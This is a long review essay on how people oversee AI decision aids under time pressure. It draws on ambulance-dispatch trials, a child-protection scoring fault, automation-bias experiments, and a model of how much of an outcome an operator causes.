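In the example, the share of alerts that are true is 0.0085 / (0.0085 + 0.0297), or about 22%. The Copenhagen figure was lower, at 17.8%, mainly because only about 0.7% of calls there concerned an arrest. Raising the sensitivity in the example to 100% would lift the share only to 25%, while raising the specificity from 97% to 99% would lift it to 46%. Developers can usually raise specificity by requiring stronger evidence before the software raises an alert, but the software then misses more arrests.

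The arithmetic shows why dispatchers might tire of alerts, but it isn't evidence that they did. The Copenhagen trial compared calls with and without alerts, but didn't compare dispatchers' responses early and late in the trial. A newer Swedish trial measured change over time and found that the odds of dispatchers following the software fell by about 2% a month, though this could be due to chance. If the fall was real and steady, it would have at least halved the odds over the trial's nearly four years.

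### Which patient should get the ambulance?

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the Swedish trial, which tested software for comparing low-priority patients waiting for the same ambulance. When at least two were waiting, dispatchers at two centres selected them and pressed a button to compare them. The software then randomly either marked the patient it rated at highest risk or kept its assessment hidden. The dispatcher consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and could choose a different patient.

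The researchers judged each choice using a score based on the ambulance crew's first measurements of vital signs, such as pulse and temperature. A choice counted as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient with the worst score, or if the scores were tied. Across 1,245 situations, dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the software's advice and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time.

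Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the software recommended in 80.9% of cases when they could see its advice, and in 54.0% when the advice was hidden. The advice therefore changed about 27 choices in every 100, for a net gain of about six correct ones. If dispatchers had always followed it, they would have been right 72.2% of the time.

The advice also seems to have shortened the discussion. The median time from comparing the patients to sending the ambulance fell from 202 to 96 seconds, although the researchers hadn't planned this analysis.

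Three things help explain why these dispatchers used the advice when those in Copenhagen seemed to make so little use of it. They had to choose someone, so following the advice required no extra ambulance. They had asked for the comparison themselves, and without help they did only slightly better than chance. Some may even have tried to get around the experiment by repeating comparisons until they received advice. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons because dispatchers repeated them before sending an ambulance, and 200 of these had first been assigned to the group without advice.

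The dispatchers took little account of how confident the software was in each recommendation, although it coloured its mark red when it was more confident and orange when it was less so. The patient it preferred was the sickest in 78.5% of the red cases and 67.4% of the orange ones, but dispatchers followed it about equally often in both (81.7% and 80.3%).

The overall benefit remains uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 (no effect) to 1.63. Spangler and colleagues stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 comparisons because one of them had to include the study in a doctoral thesis. They also warn that whether the result is statistically significant could depend on the random numbers used to fill in missing measurements. The scoping review rates the trial at high risk of bias.

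### From trials to call centres

The Copenhagen and Swedish trials were the only randomised ones among the 18 dispatch studies in the scoping review, which covers research up to August 2026. Eleven others developed models and tested them on past data, but none used independent data from elsewhere. In one of the studies, a model sent too much help less often than call-centre specialists did (31.1% of cases against 45.7%) but sent too little slightly more often (8.1% against 6.7%). Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to send too little help than too much.

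Researchers are also trying to detect other conditions. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, evaluated an AI model for stroke in an exploratory study. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026), an observational study of a specialist dispatch hub, identified three key steps in the work and found that calls took complex routes between them. A tool that detects a condition dispatchers miss could still give its advice at the wrong moment if it assumes that each call moves straight from one step to the next.

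Some call centres are using AI for less urgent work first. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reports that short-staffed centres are using it to handle non-emergency calls. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) describes how one regional centre is introducing AI in phases, including support for several languages. This fits the preference for routine tasks in Carey's survey, whose respondents also broadly agreed that AI would never replace human workers.

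Having a machine answer the non-emergency line can be dangerous, because callers don't always know whether they have an emergency. The machine has to detect when someone calling about indigestion is having a heart attack, because no dispatcher is listening who could override it.

### What ambulance crews want and fear

The ambulance crew finds out whether the information from the call was right. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 American ambulance clinicians, 19 of whom described information getting worse as it passed from the caller to the crew. Several compared it to the children's game of telephone. One had arrived at calls for abdominal pain to find patients in cardiac arrest. Dispatch software works from the same early, unreliable accounts.

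The clinicians mostly wanted help with memory, calculation and paperwork. They suggested tools that would transcribe speech, record the time of each action the crew took, track the steps in a treatment protocol, calculate or check drug doses, and draft the report. Some also wanted help with diagnosis. They rarely proposed AI for arriving at the scene or first meeting the patient, when Hou and colleagues think clinicians must be fully in charge.

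Nineteen of the 25 worried that AI would be inaccurate or make things up, which was the most common concern. Fifteen feared that it would add to their workload or distract them, and 11 feared losing professional autonomy. One paramedic thought that AI would take the thinking out of the job and leave crews as "just bodies that move other bodies around". Nine raised liability, including one who expected to be held liable for following a wrong protocol that AI had recommended.

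These numbers cover only the clinicians who raised the worry in conversation, and others may have shared it. Nearly half of the participants were basic-level technicians with an average of about two and a half years' experience. The researchers also asked participants to imagine an AI that was always accurate, so the list of wishes is a poor guide to what they would accept from a real product. A clinician who would welcome a perfect second opinion on a drug dose might not want one that is wrong one time in a hundred.

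### Spotting fires

Software that detects wildfires faces the same problem of rare events as cardiac-arrest software. A network of 1,000 cameras that each send one image a minute produces 1.44 million images a day. Even if the software wrongly detects smoke in only one image in 100,000, it will raise about 14 false alarms a day, and there may be no real fires for weeks.

Staff can quickly check an image that a machine has flagged as a possible fire. If each check takes 30 seconds, 14 false alarms a day take seven minutes of work, which is very little compared with the harm of finding a fire late. False alarms become a problem if staff send a crew before looking, or if they have dismissed so many images of fog and dust that they dismiss a real fire too. During an emergency call, by contrast, the dispatcher can check an alert only by asking a frightened caller more questions while the patient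 waits.

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), written for the European Commission by SAPEA, a group of European academies, lists wildfire prediction and monitoring among the uses of AI. It also describes drones that can follow a fire as it spreads. Software can analyse the drones' footage, but civil protection services still mostly use the raw footage, which people interpret.

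SAPEA concludes that AI works best for hazards that recur often and in similar conditions. Models learn from past events, so a changing climate can make their predictions less reliable. A model trained on twenty ordinary fire seasons may be least reliable in an extraordinary one, when the fire service needs it most. Some models also give high confidence scores to wrong predictions, so staff could not rely on the score to spot these errors.

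### Warning the public

The time available to issue a public warning ranges from seconds to days. In an earthquake, the damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres per second, so they take about 29 seconds to reach a city 100 kilometres away. If the sensors and software need 10 seconds to detect the earthquake and estimate its size, that leaves about 19 seconds to warn people in the city. If an official then took 15 seconds to approve the alert, they would have only about four seconds of warning. People within 35 kilometres of the earthquake would get no warning, however quickly the official acted.

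Officials therefore have to decide before the earthquake how strong the predicted shaking must be to trigger an alert and who will receive it. They can cancel a false alert afterwards, but in practice nobody can veto one before it goes out.

A flood usually gives officials longer to weigh a forecast, consult people who know the area and decide whether to order an evacuation. SAPEA reports that AI weather models have outperformed the best conventional ones, including at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones. It also warns that a flood model that works in one river basin may fail in another where the terrain, sensors or historical records differ.

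Even a good forecast leaves a hard decision. Suppose that evacuating a district costs €1 million and that failing to evacuate before a flood would cause €20 million of avoidable harm, if one can put a price on it. Evacuation is worthwhile when

probability of a flood > cost of evacuating / avoidable harm,

which here is 5%. An official who orders an evacuation whenever the forecast says exactly 5% will be making a sensible choice each time, but 19 of every 20 evacuations will turn out to have been unnecessary. Residents may then suffer from alarm fatigue and stay at home for the twentieth. The official can't avoid this simply by waiting for more certainty, because the roads may be under water by then.

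The rule also depends on the forecast's probability being right. If the model puts the chance of a flood at 2% when it is really 8%, the official will leave people where they are. And the calculation doesn't settle who should be evacuated first when there aren't enough buses. SAPEA advises against leaving such moral trade-offs to AI, partly because people disagree about the values involved and a model can't negotiate between them.

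SAPEA's group is wary of making human approval a formality. It points out that a person in the loop has real control only if they can understand and question the recommendation. It asks for tools that tell responders how uncertain they are and when not to use them, and for backup methods that still work when a disaster has knocked out communications. It also says that emergency services may hesitate to use AI for real-time decisions without clear approval or standards, because they fear what would happen if it failed. (European law may class dispatch software as high-risk.)

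The group based this advice on a literature review completed in less than six months, rather than on tests of particular tools or a survey of responders. It found no evidence yet on how much human control different uses of AI in crisis management need.

### When child-protection staff saw the wrong score

Child-protection workers also decide from a telephone call, but they usually know more about the people involved than an ambulance dispatcher does. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they can look up a family's earlier contacts with the authorities before deciding whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county gave them software that summarised these records as a score from 1 to 20. If the software predicted a high enough risk that the authorities would later remove a child from home, it also showed a "mandatory" label. The call worker could still decide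 against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

The county then discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the software had shown staff some scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses this fault to compare the scores that staff saw with the ones they should have seen. The analysis covered 11,802 reports from before and after the software arrived.

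Staff paid some attention to the software. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they began using it, but chose different ones. Of the cases that the software would have labelled mandatory if it had worked properly, they investigated 58% before and 71% after.

But they didn't always follow it. They investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the cases where the correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Among the families they visited in that range, social workers later opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the staff had been right to worry.

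De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can protect against a machine's errors if they are free to contradict it. That's a fair reading, but staff may often have decided from the call and the records without giving the score much weight, and so avoided its errors rather than corrected them. Among the cases with the highest correct scores, staff were about equally likely to investigate regardless of the displayed score. The study also compares the displayed score with the one the software should have produced, which could itself be wrong about the danger to the child.

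The conditions were favourable because staff could see the original records, had time to read them and had learned to do the job before the software existed. The pilots who shut down the wrong engine also had contrary evidence available, but they were dealing with an emergency at the same time. The study also excludes the calls where haste might matter most. The law required staff to investigate certain reports, including those of bodily injury or sexual abuse, so they had no decision to make.

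De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore ask whether workers who start after the software was introduced would also notice its errors. A worker who has always had the score may never learn to judge a family's records without it, and the county would discover this only when the score was wrong again.

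## Which designs and procedures help people decide well in little time?

New child-protection workers might learn to judge a family's records for themselves if the county hid the score until they had made a first judgement. Designers of other systems have tried the same idea, along with explanations, warnings and training, to get operators to think about the evidence before accepting advice. That thinking takes time, so a measure that prevents errors in a quiet office may take longer than an operator has in an emergency.

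### Advice before or after a first judgement

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested whether it matters when people see AI advice. Participants recruited online played doctors choosing a medicine for each of a series of sick aliens. The screen showed the alien's symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines, which was enough information to find the best answer. The best medicine scored 1, a second-best one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of puzzles, a second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%, so anyone who always copied it would have averaged 0.70.

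Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. In the main experiment, with 316 people, some also had a timer that allowed 60 seconds for each alien. When it ran out, the numbers turned red, but participants could keep going. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that participants gave as their own answer.

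| | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, no AI | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| No timer, advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No timer, own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Timer, no AI | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Timer, advice first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Timer, own answer first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

The order made little difference unless people were timed. Under the timer, people who saw the AI's advice first were 14 seconds faster but copied many more of its mistakes. Their scores were still almost as high, partly because the AI gave bad or second-best advice in only 40% of puzzles. A 15-point difference in over-reliance therefore affects about 6 answers in every 100, some worth only half a point.

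The extra 14 seconds matter more when other people are waiting. At these speeds, someone working for 20 minutes would treat about 29 aliens if they saw the advice first, but only 22 if they had to answer before seeing it. Multiplying by the average scores gives about 22 points against 17. A dispatcher with a queue of callers would lose a lot by working in the slower order, while an officer with a single target to judge would lose only the 14 seconds.

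Answering before seeing the AI's advice, the slower order, may also suit some people better than others. Swaroop and colleagues further analysed hurried participants who received a random mix of arrangements, comparing those who copied more of the AI's mistakes with those who copied fewer. On hard puzzles, answering first raised the heavy copiers' average score from 55% to 70%. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with the advice first. People's tendency to copy was fairly stable during the session, so an organisation could look for it in training, although this analysis was exploratory and needs repeating.

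An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, alternated periods with and without a timer. After working with the timer, participants kept up much the same pace without it. Control room staff who have just come through a rush may therefore need a reminder to return to careful checking.

Other experiments show that both orders have drawbacks. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with almost 20,000 participants. In one, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first were more accurate overall, but it misled them more when it was wrong. Doctors who gave their own opinion first sometimes clung to it, or trusted the AI too much after it had agreed with them.

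It's unclear how time pressure affects people when they reconsider a decision after seeing an AI's advice. Romeo and Conti report that in an experiment by Cao and colleagues, giving people less time to reconsider increased the AI's influence. Swaroop and colleagues report that the same experiment usually showed less reliance on the AI. The experiment had only 40 participants and its results varied by task, so it can't settle the question.

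The alien puzzles probably exaggerate how often experienced staff would copy an AI's mistake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that researchers found little or no automation bias when experts did tasks that matched their real work, and more when paid online participants did unfamiliar tasks. But Rosbach and colleagues found that even pathologists doing a familiar task relied more on AI when they were rushed.

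### Explanations that take longer than the decision

An explanation can help an operator catch an error if checking the explanation is quicker than working out the answer. In the alien task, the AI named an intermediate symptom that led to its recommended medicine, and participants could look up that symptom in the rules. A study of 731 people solving mazes, reviewed by Romeo and Conti, also suggested that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the problem is hard and the explanation is easy to follow.

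Some software for reading mammograms colours the parts of the image that most affected its result. These heat maps show radiologists where to look, but not whether the software has interpreted those areas correctly. In a study of 92 radiologists, they improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to promote over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest.

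Making explanations longer or shorter doesn't reliably solve the problem. Romeo and Conti found that complex explanations could overload people, while very simple ones were especially misleading when the advice was wrong. People may also trust a system simply because it gives an explanation. In one study, explanations made users more confident without correcting their first impressions of the system. This is worrying because Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it more.

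In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some received explanations from ChatGPT, which can write a plausible reason for almost any answer. Without a time limit, these explanations helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. With a 30-second limit, most of that benefit disappeared. Participants took only 20 seconds on average, so telling them that they had time to spare might have helped.

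In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations changed how much people relied on an AI but not how accurate their decisions were. People were best at telling right advice from wrong when they saw only the prediction. Those who received the most persuasive explanations took longest to answer, even though the researchers started timing only after the whole explanation had appeared.

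Reading an explanation also takes time in an emergency. At four words a second, a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds to read, longer than the 12 seconds that hurried participants had for a whole decision in Tatasciore and Loft's vehicle task. A single piece of evidence that the operator can check at a glance is probably more useful. On the Vincennes, that would have been the aircraft's altitude, displayed beside the label that identified it as a fighter. Longer explanations may suit training and reviews after the event better. More detail can also make people more willing to accept advice, as it may have done for the Israeli soldiers, without making them better at judging it.

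### Deliberate friction

Some designers use cognitive forcing functions, which are features that interrupt quick agreement with advice, for example by making people wait for it, ask for it or give their own answer first. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 199 people in which such features reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants liked the forcing functions less because they demanded more thought.

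Jovchevski and colleagues propose two other kinds of friction. A "reflection machine" asks the operator questions, such as whether there is another interpretation or what the recommendation may not account for. A "defeater" gives the operator a reason to doubt the recommendation, such as a warning that the underlying data are unreliable or evidence for a different answer. For instance, if software recommends one diagnosis, a defeater could display laboratory results that fit another.

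Defeaters seem to suit urgent work better than questions do, because an operator can read "aircraft climbing" in a second or two but needs longer to answer a question about alternative interpretations. However, someone has to decide which contrary evidence is strong enough to display. If the system shows contrary evidence beside every recommendation, operators will learn to ignore it, as they do false alarms.

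Jovchevski and colleagues argue for these tools on philosophical grounds and did not test them in emergencies. They acknowledge that reflection machines need at least a little time to spare, and that operators may come to answer the questions mechanically. They suggest that armed forces could use the machines at suitable points in an operation, including before it begins. A planner could then spend ten minutes questioning the choice of a target that an operator would later have only seconds to reconsider.

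Organisations often make it harder to reject an AI's advice than to accept it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct the wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. Jovchevski and colleagues likewise warn that people will challenge a system less if they must justify every departure from its advice. Allegheny County created a similar obstacle when it required a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory label. At a minimum, rejecting advice should take no more clicks than accepting it.

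People also reject correct advice, as Kahn and colleagues found among both cadets and civilians. If operators already distrust a good system, making its advice harder to accept but not harder to reject could cause more errors than it prevents.

### Practising with a machine that fails

Training takes hours beforehand but may add no time during the emergency. In the life-support experiments, people who had seen the aid fail in training checked it more. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes a flight-simulator study in which people who were taught about automation bias and told to check the system did better than people who were only prompted to check it. Crews of two were as prone to the bias as individuals.

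However, if the software fails in every exercise, crews will learn to distrust it. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Practice errors should resemble real ones, and trainees should also learn how rare the real ones are. Patriot crews, for example, could have practised with friendly aircraft that the computer mistook for missiles, since operational tests had already revealed that problem.

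A warning takes less effort to provide than a training course. To test one, Kupfer and colleagues gave 93 people, mostly psychology students, two tasks. In each, participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten job applicants. A dashboard rated the applicants, but the researchers had built three errors into each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated another because it failed to recognise an academic title.

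One group received only basic instructions. A second group also read how the AI worked and that similar systems had made errors, and was told to check all the relevant information. A third group read that European data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and required them to verify the ratings, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the group with basic instructions. In the second, the warned group spent 32 seconds on the most detailed records, compared with 15 in the other group. Both groups spent about the same total time on the applicants' pages in that task (337 seconds for the warned group and 344 for the other), so the warning seems to have changed where people looked more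 than how long they spent.

The warning didn't clearly improve participants' choices. Those who received it picked an average of 4.39 of the five right applicants in both tasks, while the group with basic instructions picked 4.10 and then 4.46. Scores were already high, so there was little room for improvement. The warned participants still rated their own decisions more highly. Across all the groups, people who checked more chose better, but they may just have been more careful.

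The job applicants could wait ten minutes, but an operator with time for only one or two checks has to know what to check. The warning "this system sometimes mistakes a descending jet for a missile" is therefore likely to be more useful than "this system can make errors".

### Telling people they are accountable

The notice about responsibility had less effect than the warning. Kupfer and colleagues confirmed that participants who read it felt more responsible than the group with basic instructions (an average of 3.5 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale). But these participants didn't check significantly more or choose better applicants.

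In a flight simulator study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer commission and omission errors, according to Jovchevski and colleagues. People accountable only for tracking, a different part of the task, did not benefit.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability may work when it concerns how people decide, but not when it concerns the result. This doesn't fit the earlier study well, because overall performance is itself a result. Kupfer and colleagues also point out that participants in any experiment expect to be evaluated, so a notice may add little. The extra effort may also have helped more in the simulator, where people could compare the automation with their instruments, than on a dashboard with dozens of pages.

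Studies of professional pilots suggest that feeling accountable matters more than being told so. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability did not significantly change pilots' performance. But *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check, so the feeling may not have caused the checking.

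Financial penalties did not consistently help either. When Haduong and Smith deducted 80 cents for each wrong answer, participants spent 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed, so in an emergency the extra time would have been almost entirely wasted.

Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy. That seems too strong given the flight-simulator result, but an organisation shouldn't count on a notice to make its operators careful. Accountability can give people a reason to check, but not the evidence or time to do it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a very strong reason to get the answer right, because they believed a missile was coming at them.

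### Deciding before the emergency

If an operator has no time to think, someone else can do some of the thinking beforehand. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues for this in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that doesn't represent the Academy's view. He considers last-moment human overrides the least reliable safeguard against a military system's errors.

In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers then see a white van that may be harmless. They have to judge from its movements, its timing and other weak clues. If the clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, developers can in principle build them into a model. If not, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. Either way, someone has to decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable in order to miss fewer threats. Santoro thinks senior people should settle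 that trade-off in advance, so that it doesn't vary with each operator's nerves. During operations, people would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing individual decisions.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that keeping a human in the loop gives a false sense of security. One of the paper's examples is a good hands-off rule for launching an F/A-18 by catapult from an aircraft carrier. The pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because the computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy's flight manual states that "the pilot should attempt to remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely. Kahn thinks armed forces are well placed to make such rules work because they control how their people test, train and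 operate.

But rules set in advance may not fit a war, where conditions change more than they do between catapult launches. In Patriot's case, people had made the important decisions in advance, as Santoro recommends, but they had planned for a heavy missile attack, not for the mostly friendly aircraft over Iraq.

Santoro replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a single operator under extreme pressure is unlikely to do better. This is persuasive when the operator sees only what the system sees, and he limits his claim to that case. Often, though, the operator has evidence the system lacks, and can override it for that reason rather than because they read the same evidence differently. A soldier may see children climb out of the van, or a dispatcher may hear the supposedly unconscious patient talking.

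Watching for patterns also has a drawback, because a pattern appears only after several errors. The second mistaken Patriot shootdown came 11 days after the first. That was enough time to change the rules, which supports the case for monitoring. But two people had already died, and monitors would have had only one clear error to learn from.

Rules written in advance also face a moral objection. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a person in the loop has a duty to consider the reasons that apply to the particular case, and that a system's good record isn't enough to justify a decision about someone's life. Someone writing a rule months earlier can't consider the particular van it will be applied to. The objection is weaker for an ambulance call, where the main effect of a mistaken rule may be a wasted trip.

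The best pre-set rule would include its own limits. It would state the conditions in which the organisation tested the system, name who can suspend the rule and list the events that suspend it automatically, such as a single attack on a friendly aircraft. An operator with evidence that the system lacks could still stop an individual action. People can follow such a rule in almost no time, though writing and testing it may take weeks.

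### Fitting the safeguard to the time available

An organisation can find out which safeguards it has time for by timing complete checks in a realistic drill, with planted errors and the usual interruptions. It should plan for slow checks, for example by using the time within which people finish nine checks in ten, because a plan based on the average will leave many cases unfinished. The time available for checking is the time budget minus the seconds needed to notice the recommendation and carry out the decision.

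The check has to fit into that remainder. The staff also need enough time for all the cases together:

cases per hour × seconds of work per case ≤ staff × 3,600 × share of the hour they can spend on cases.

That share is less than one because people need breaks and cases tend to arrive in clusters. Adding staff helps when there are too many cases, but usually not when a single check takes too long, because two people can't look at the same screen twice as fast as one.

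| What the drill shows | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|
| Checks fit and improve decisions, and not acting is the safer default | Approval before each action |
| Checks fit and improve decisions, and acting is the safer default | Automatic action with a veto |
| Each check fits, but there are too many cases | More staff, a slower tempo, or pre-set rules for routine cases |
| A single check doesn't fit | Pre-set rules or a slower tempo |
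| Checks fit but make decisions worse | Better evidence or training, with pre-set rules until then |

Suppose that software recommends which rescue boat to send to each caller during a flood. A recommendation is good for 120 seconds before the boats' positions change too much. Coordinators need 10 seconds to notice it and 20 to give the order, which leaves 90 for checking. Suppose also that their average checking times match those of the hurried participants in the alien experiment, at 41 seconds with the advice first and 55 with their own judgement first. If nine in ten checks take no more than 65 and 85 seconds respectively, both fit. (Everything in this example except the two averages is invented.)

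At the peak of the flood, the centre receives 90 recommendations an hour. Including the 30 seconds for noticing and ordering, each case takes 71 seconds of work if the coordinator sees the advice first, or 85 if they make their own judgement first. That is 6,390 or 7,650 seconds an hour. If each coordinator can spend 75% of the hour, or 2,700 seconds, on cases, the centre needs 2.4 or 2.8 coordinators. It must employ three in either case, so it can ask them to make their own judgement first without hiring anyone else.

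The checks must also correct more decisions than they spoil. If the software is right 90% of the time, the share of its errors that coordinators catch must be more than nine times the share of its right answers that they spoil. In this example they catch 60% of the errors and spoil 5% of the right answers, a ratio of 12, so checking is worthwhile. The centre chooses a veto because a boat sent to the wrong house can still turn round, while one that never leaves can't rescue anyone. The software therefore sends the boat after 100 seconds unless a coordinator has stopped it.

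If only two coordinators are on duty, they have 5,400 seconds an hour between them. That is enough for 63 of the 90 cases if they judge each one before seeing the software's advice, or 76 if they see the advice first. The centre can't ask people on rooftops to wait, although a military unit planning strikes on fixed buildings could propose fewer each day. But the centre could have agreed before the flood to send a boat automatically when the software recommends the nearest free one. If that rule covers 30 cases an hour, the two coordinators can check the other 60 in 5,100 seconds, even judging first.

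Then a levee breaks, and recommendations stay valid for only 60 seconds. That leaves 30 seconds for a check that takes 41 seconds on average even in the faster order, and adding ten coordinators wouldn't shorten each check. The centre should now send every boat by the pre-agreed rule. The coordinators can stop checking individual recommendations and listen to the crews, who will be the first to know if the software keeps sending boats down a blocked street.

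## How much does the operator contribute to the outcome?

Once the levee breaks in the flood example, the coordinators no longer affect where any single boat goes. Before that, they check most of the software's recommendations, but if they nearly always agree with them, it's hard to say how much they affect the result. Douer and Meyer calculate the operator's share of causal responsibility as the fraction of the uncertainty about the operator's actions that remains once the machine's output is known.

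### The uncertainty the machine leaves open

The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an operator always does the same thing, there is no uncertainty and the entropy is zero. If two actions are equally likely, as with a fair coin, the entropy is one bit, the maximum for two options. An operator who fires in 20% of cases comes in between, at 0.72 bits, because someone who always guessed "no" would usually be right. For an action with probability *p*, the entropy is

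*h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Let *Y* be the machine's output and *Z* the action that follows. *H*(*Z*) is the total uncertainty about the action, and *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. Then

operator's share = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

The operator's share is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the action, and 1 if the output doesn't help predict the action.

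Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine labels 20% of objects as targets. The operator engages 95% of those and 2% of the rest.

1. Overall, the operator engages 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.206 of the objects, so the total uncertainty is *h*(0.206) = 0.734 bits.
2. When the label is "target", the remaining uncertainty is *h*(0.95) = 0.286 bits. Otherwise it is *h*(0.02) = 0.141 bits.
3. On average, 0.2 × 0.286 + 0.8 × 0.141 = 0.170 bits remain.
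4. The operator's share is 0.170 / 0.734, or about 0.23.

A more compliant operator engages 99% of the labelled targets and 0.2% of the rest. The total uncertainty about whether the operator engages is then 0.721 bits, of which 0.033 bits remain once the label is known, so the operator's share is about 0.05.

The first operator departs from the machine's label in 26 of every 1,000 cases, and the second in fewer than four. A share of 0.23 therefore doesn't mean that the operator decided 23% of the engagements. Rare departures raise the share by more than their frequency alone would because they are hard to predict.

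### When the machine is much better

Douer and Meyer used a simplified weapon system to work out what share of the outcome an ideal operator would contribute. The machine labels each object as a target or not, and the operator decides whether to engage it. The operator also has separate information, such as a camera image when the machine uses radar, and knows how reliable the machine is.

The operator's share of the outcome depends mainly on whether the operator or the machine is better at telling targets from other objects. Douer and Meyer measure this ability as sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between the average reading for a target and the average reading for anything else. When the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share is below 20%, and at more than three times it is very close to zero. When the machine's sensitivity is less than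 a third of the operator's, the operator contributes almost everything. When the two are equally sensitive, the operator's share is 40% to 60% if both are accurate and 60% to 80% if both are poor, since a poor machine's advice adds little.

A low share in this model isn't a sign of automation bias, because the ideal operator weighs all the evidence correctly.

The share also depends on whether the operator and the machine's designers worry about the same mistakes. The designers might set a machine to flag anything that could be a missile, while the operator is more afraid of shooting down an airliner. Even if the machine is three times as sensitive, the operator should discount some of its warnings. In Douer and Meyer's example, the operator's share rises from less than 10% to between 40% and 50% when the two decision thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten.

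Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be futile, because the human may have no real effect on what an advanced system does. They make an exception for people who add something the machine lacks, such as independent information, and this covers many operators. The gap in ability between human and machine may also be smaller than in the model's extreme cases. In the luggage-screening experiment with 5-second and 10-second limits, the aid's sensitivity was only about 1.3 times that of the hurried participants.

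### Predicted, measured and felt

Real operators don't weigh evidence perfectly, so in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did. Sixty students played quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. A red or green light showed whether an automated aid had classified the item as defective. Half the students had an easier task, with less overlap, and every student worked with both a weak aid, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87% of the time.

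A second experiment gave 30 students the harder version of the task and two strong aids. One had the threshold that suited the students' payoffs. The other was set to flag defects so readily that it also flagged 65% of the good items.

| Operator and aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak operator, weak aid | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak operator, strong aid | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
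| Strong operator, weak aid | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong operator, strong aid | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak operator, strong aid (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak operator, strong aid that flagged too much | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The predicted and measured shares rise and fall together across the six rows, with a correlation of 0.98, but correlation doesn't measure how close the values are. The predictions run from 12% to 87%, while the measured shares run only from 43% to 85%. The model ranks the situations well but badly underestimates how much weak operators interfere with a strong aid.

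Together, weak operators and the strong aid reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the aid alone had 2.3. The operators would have done better to ignore the rectangle and copy the aid's light. Douer and Meyer attribute their interference to people overestimating their own ability.

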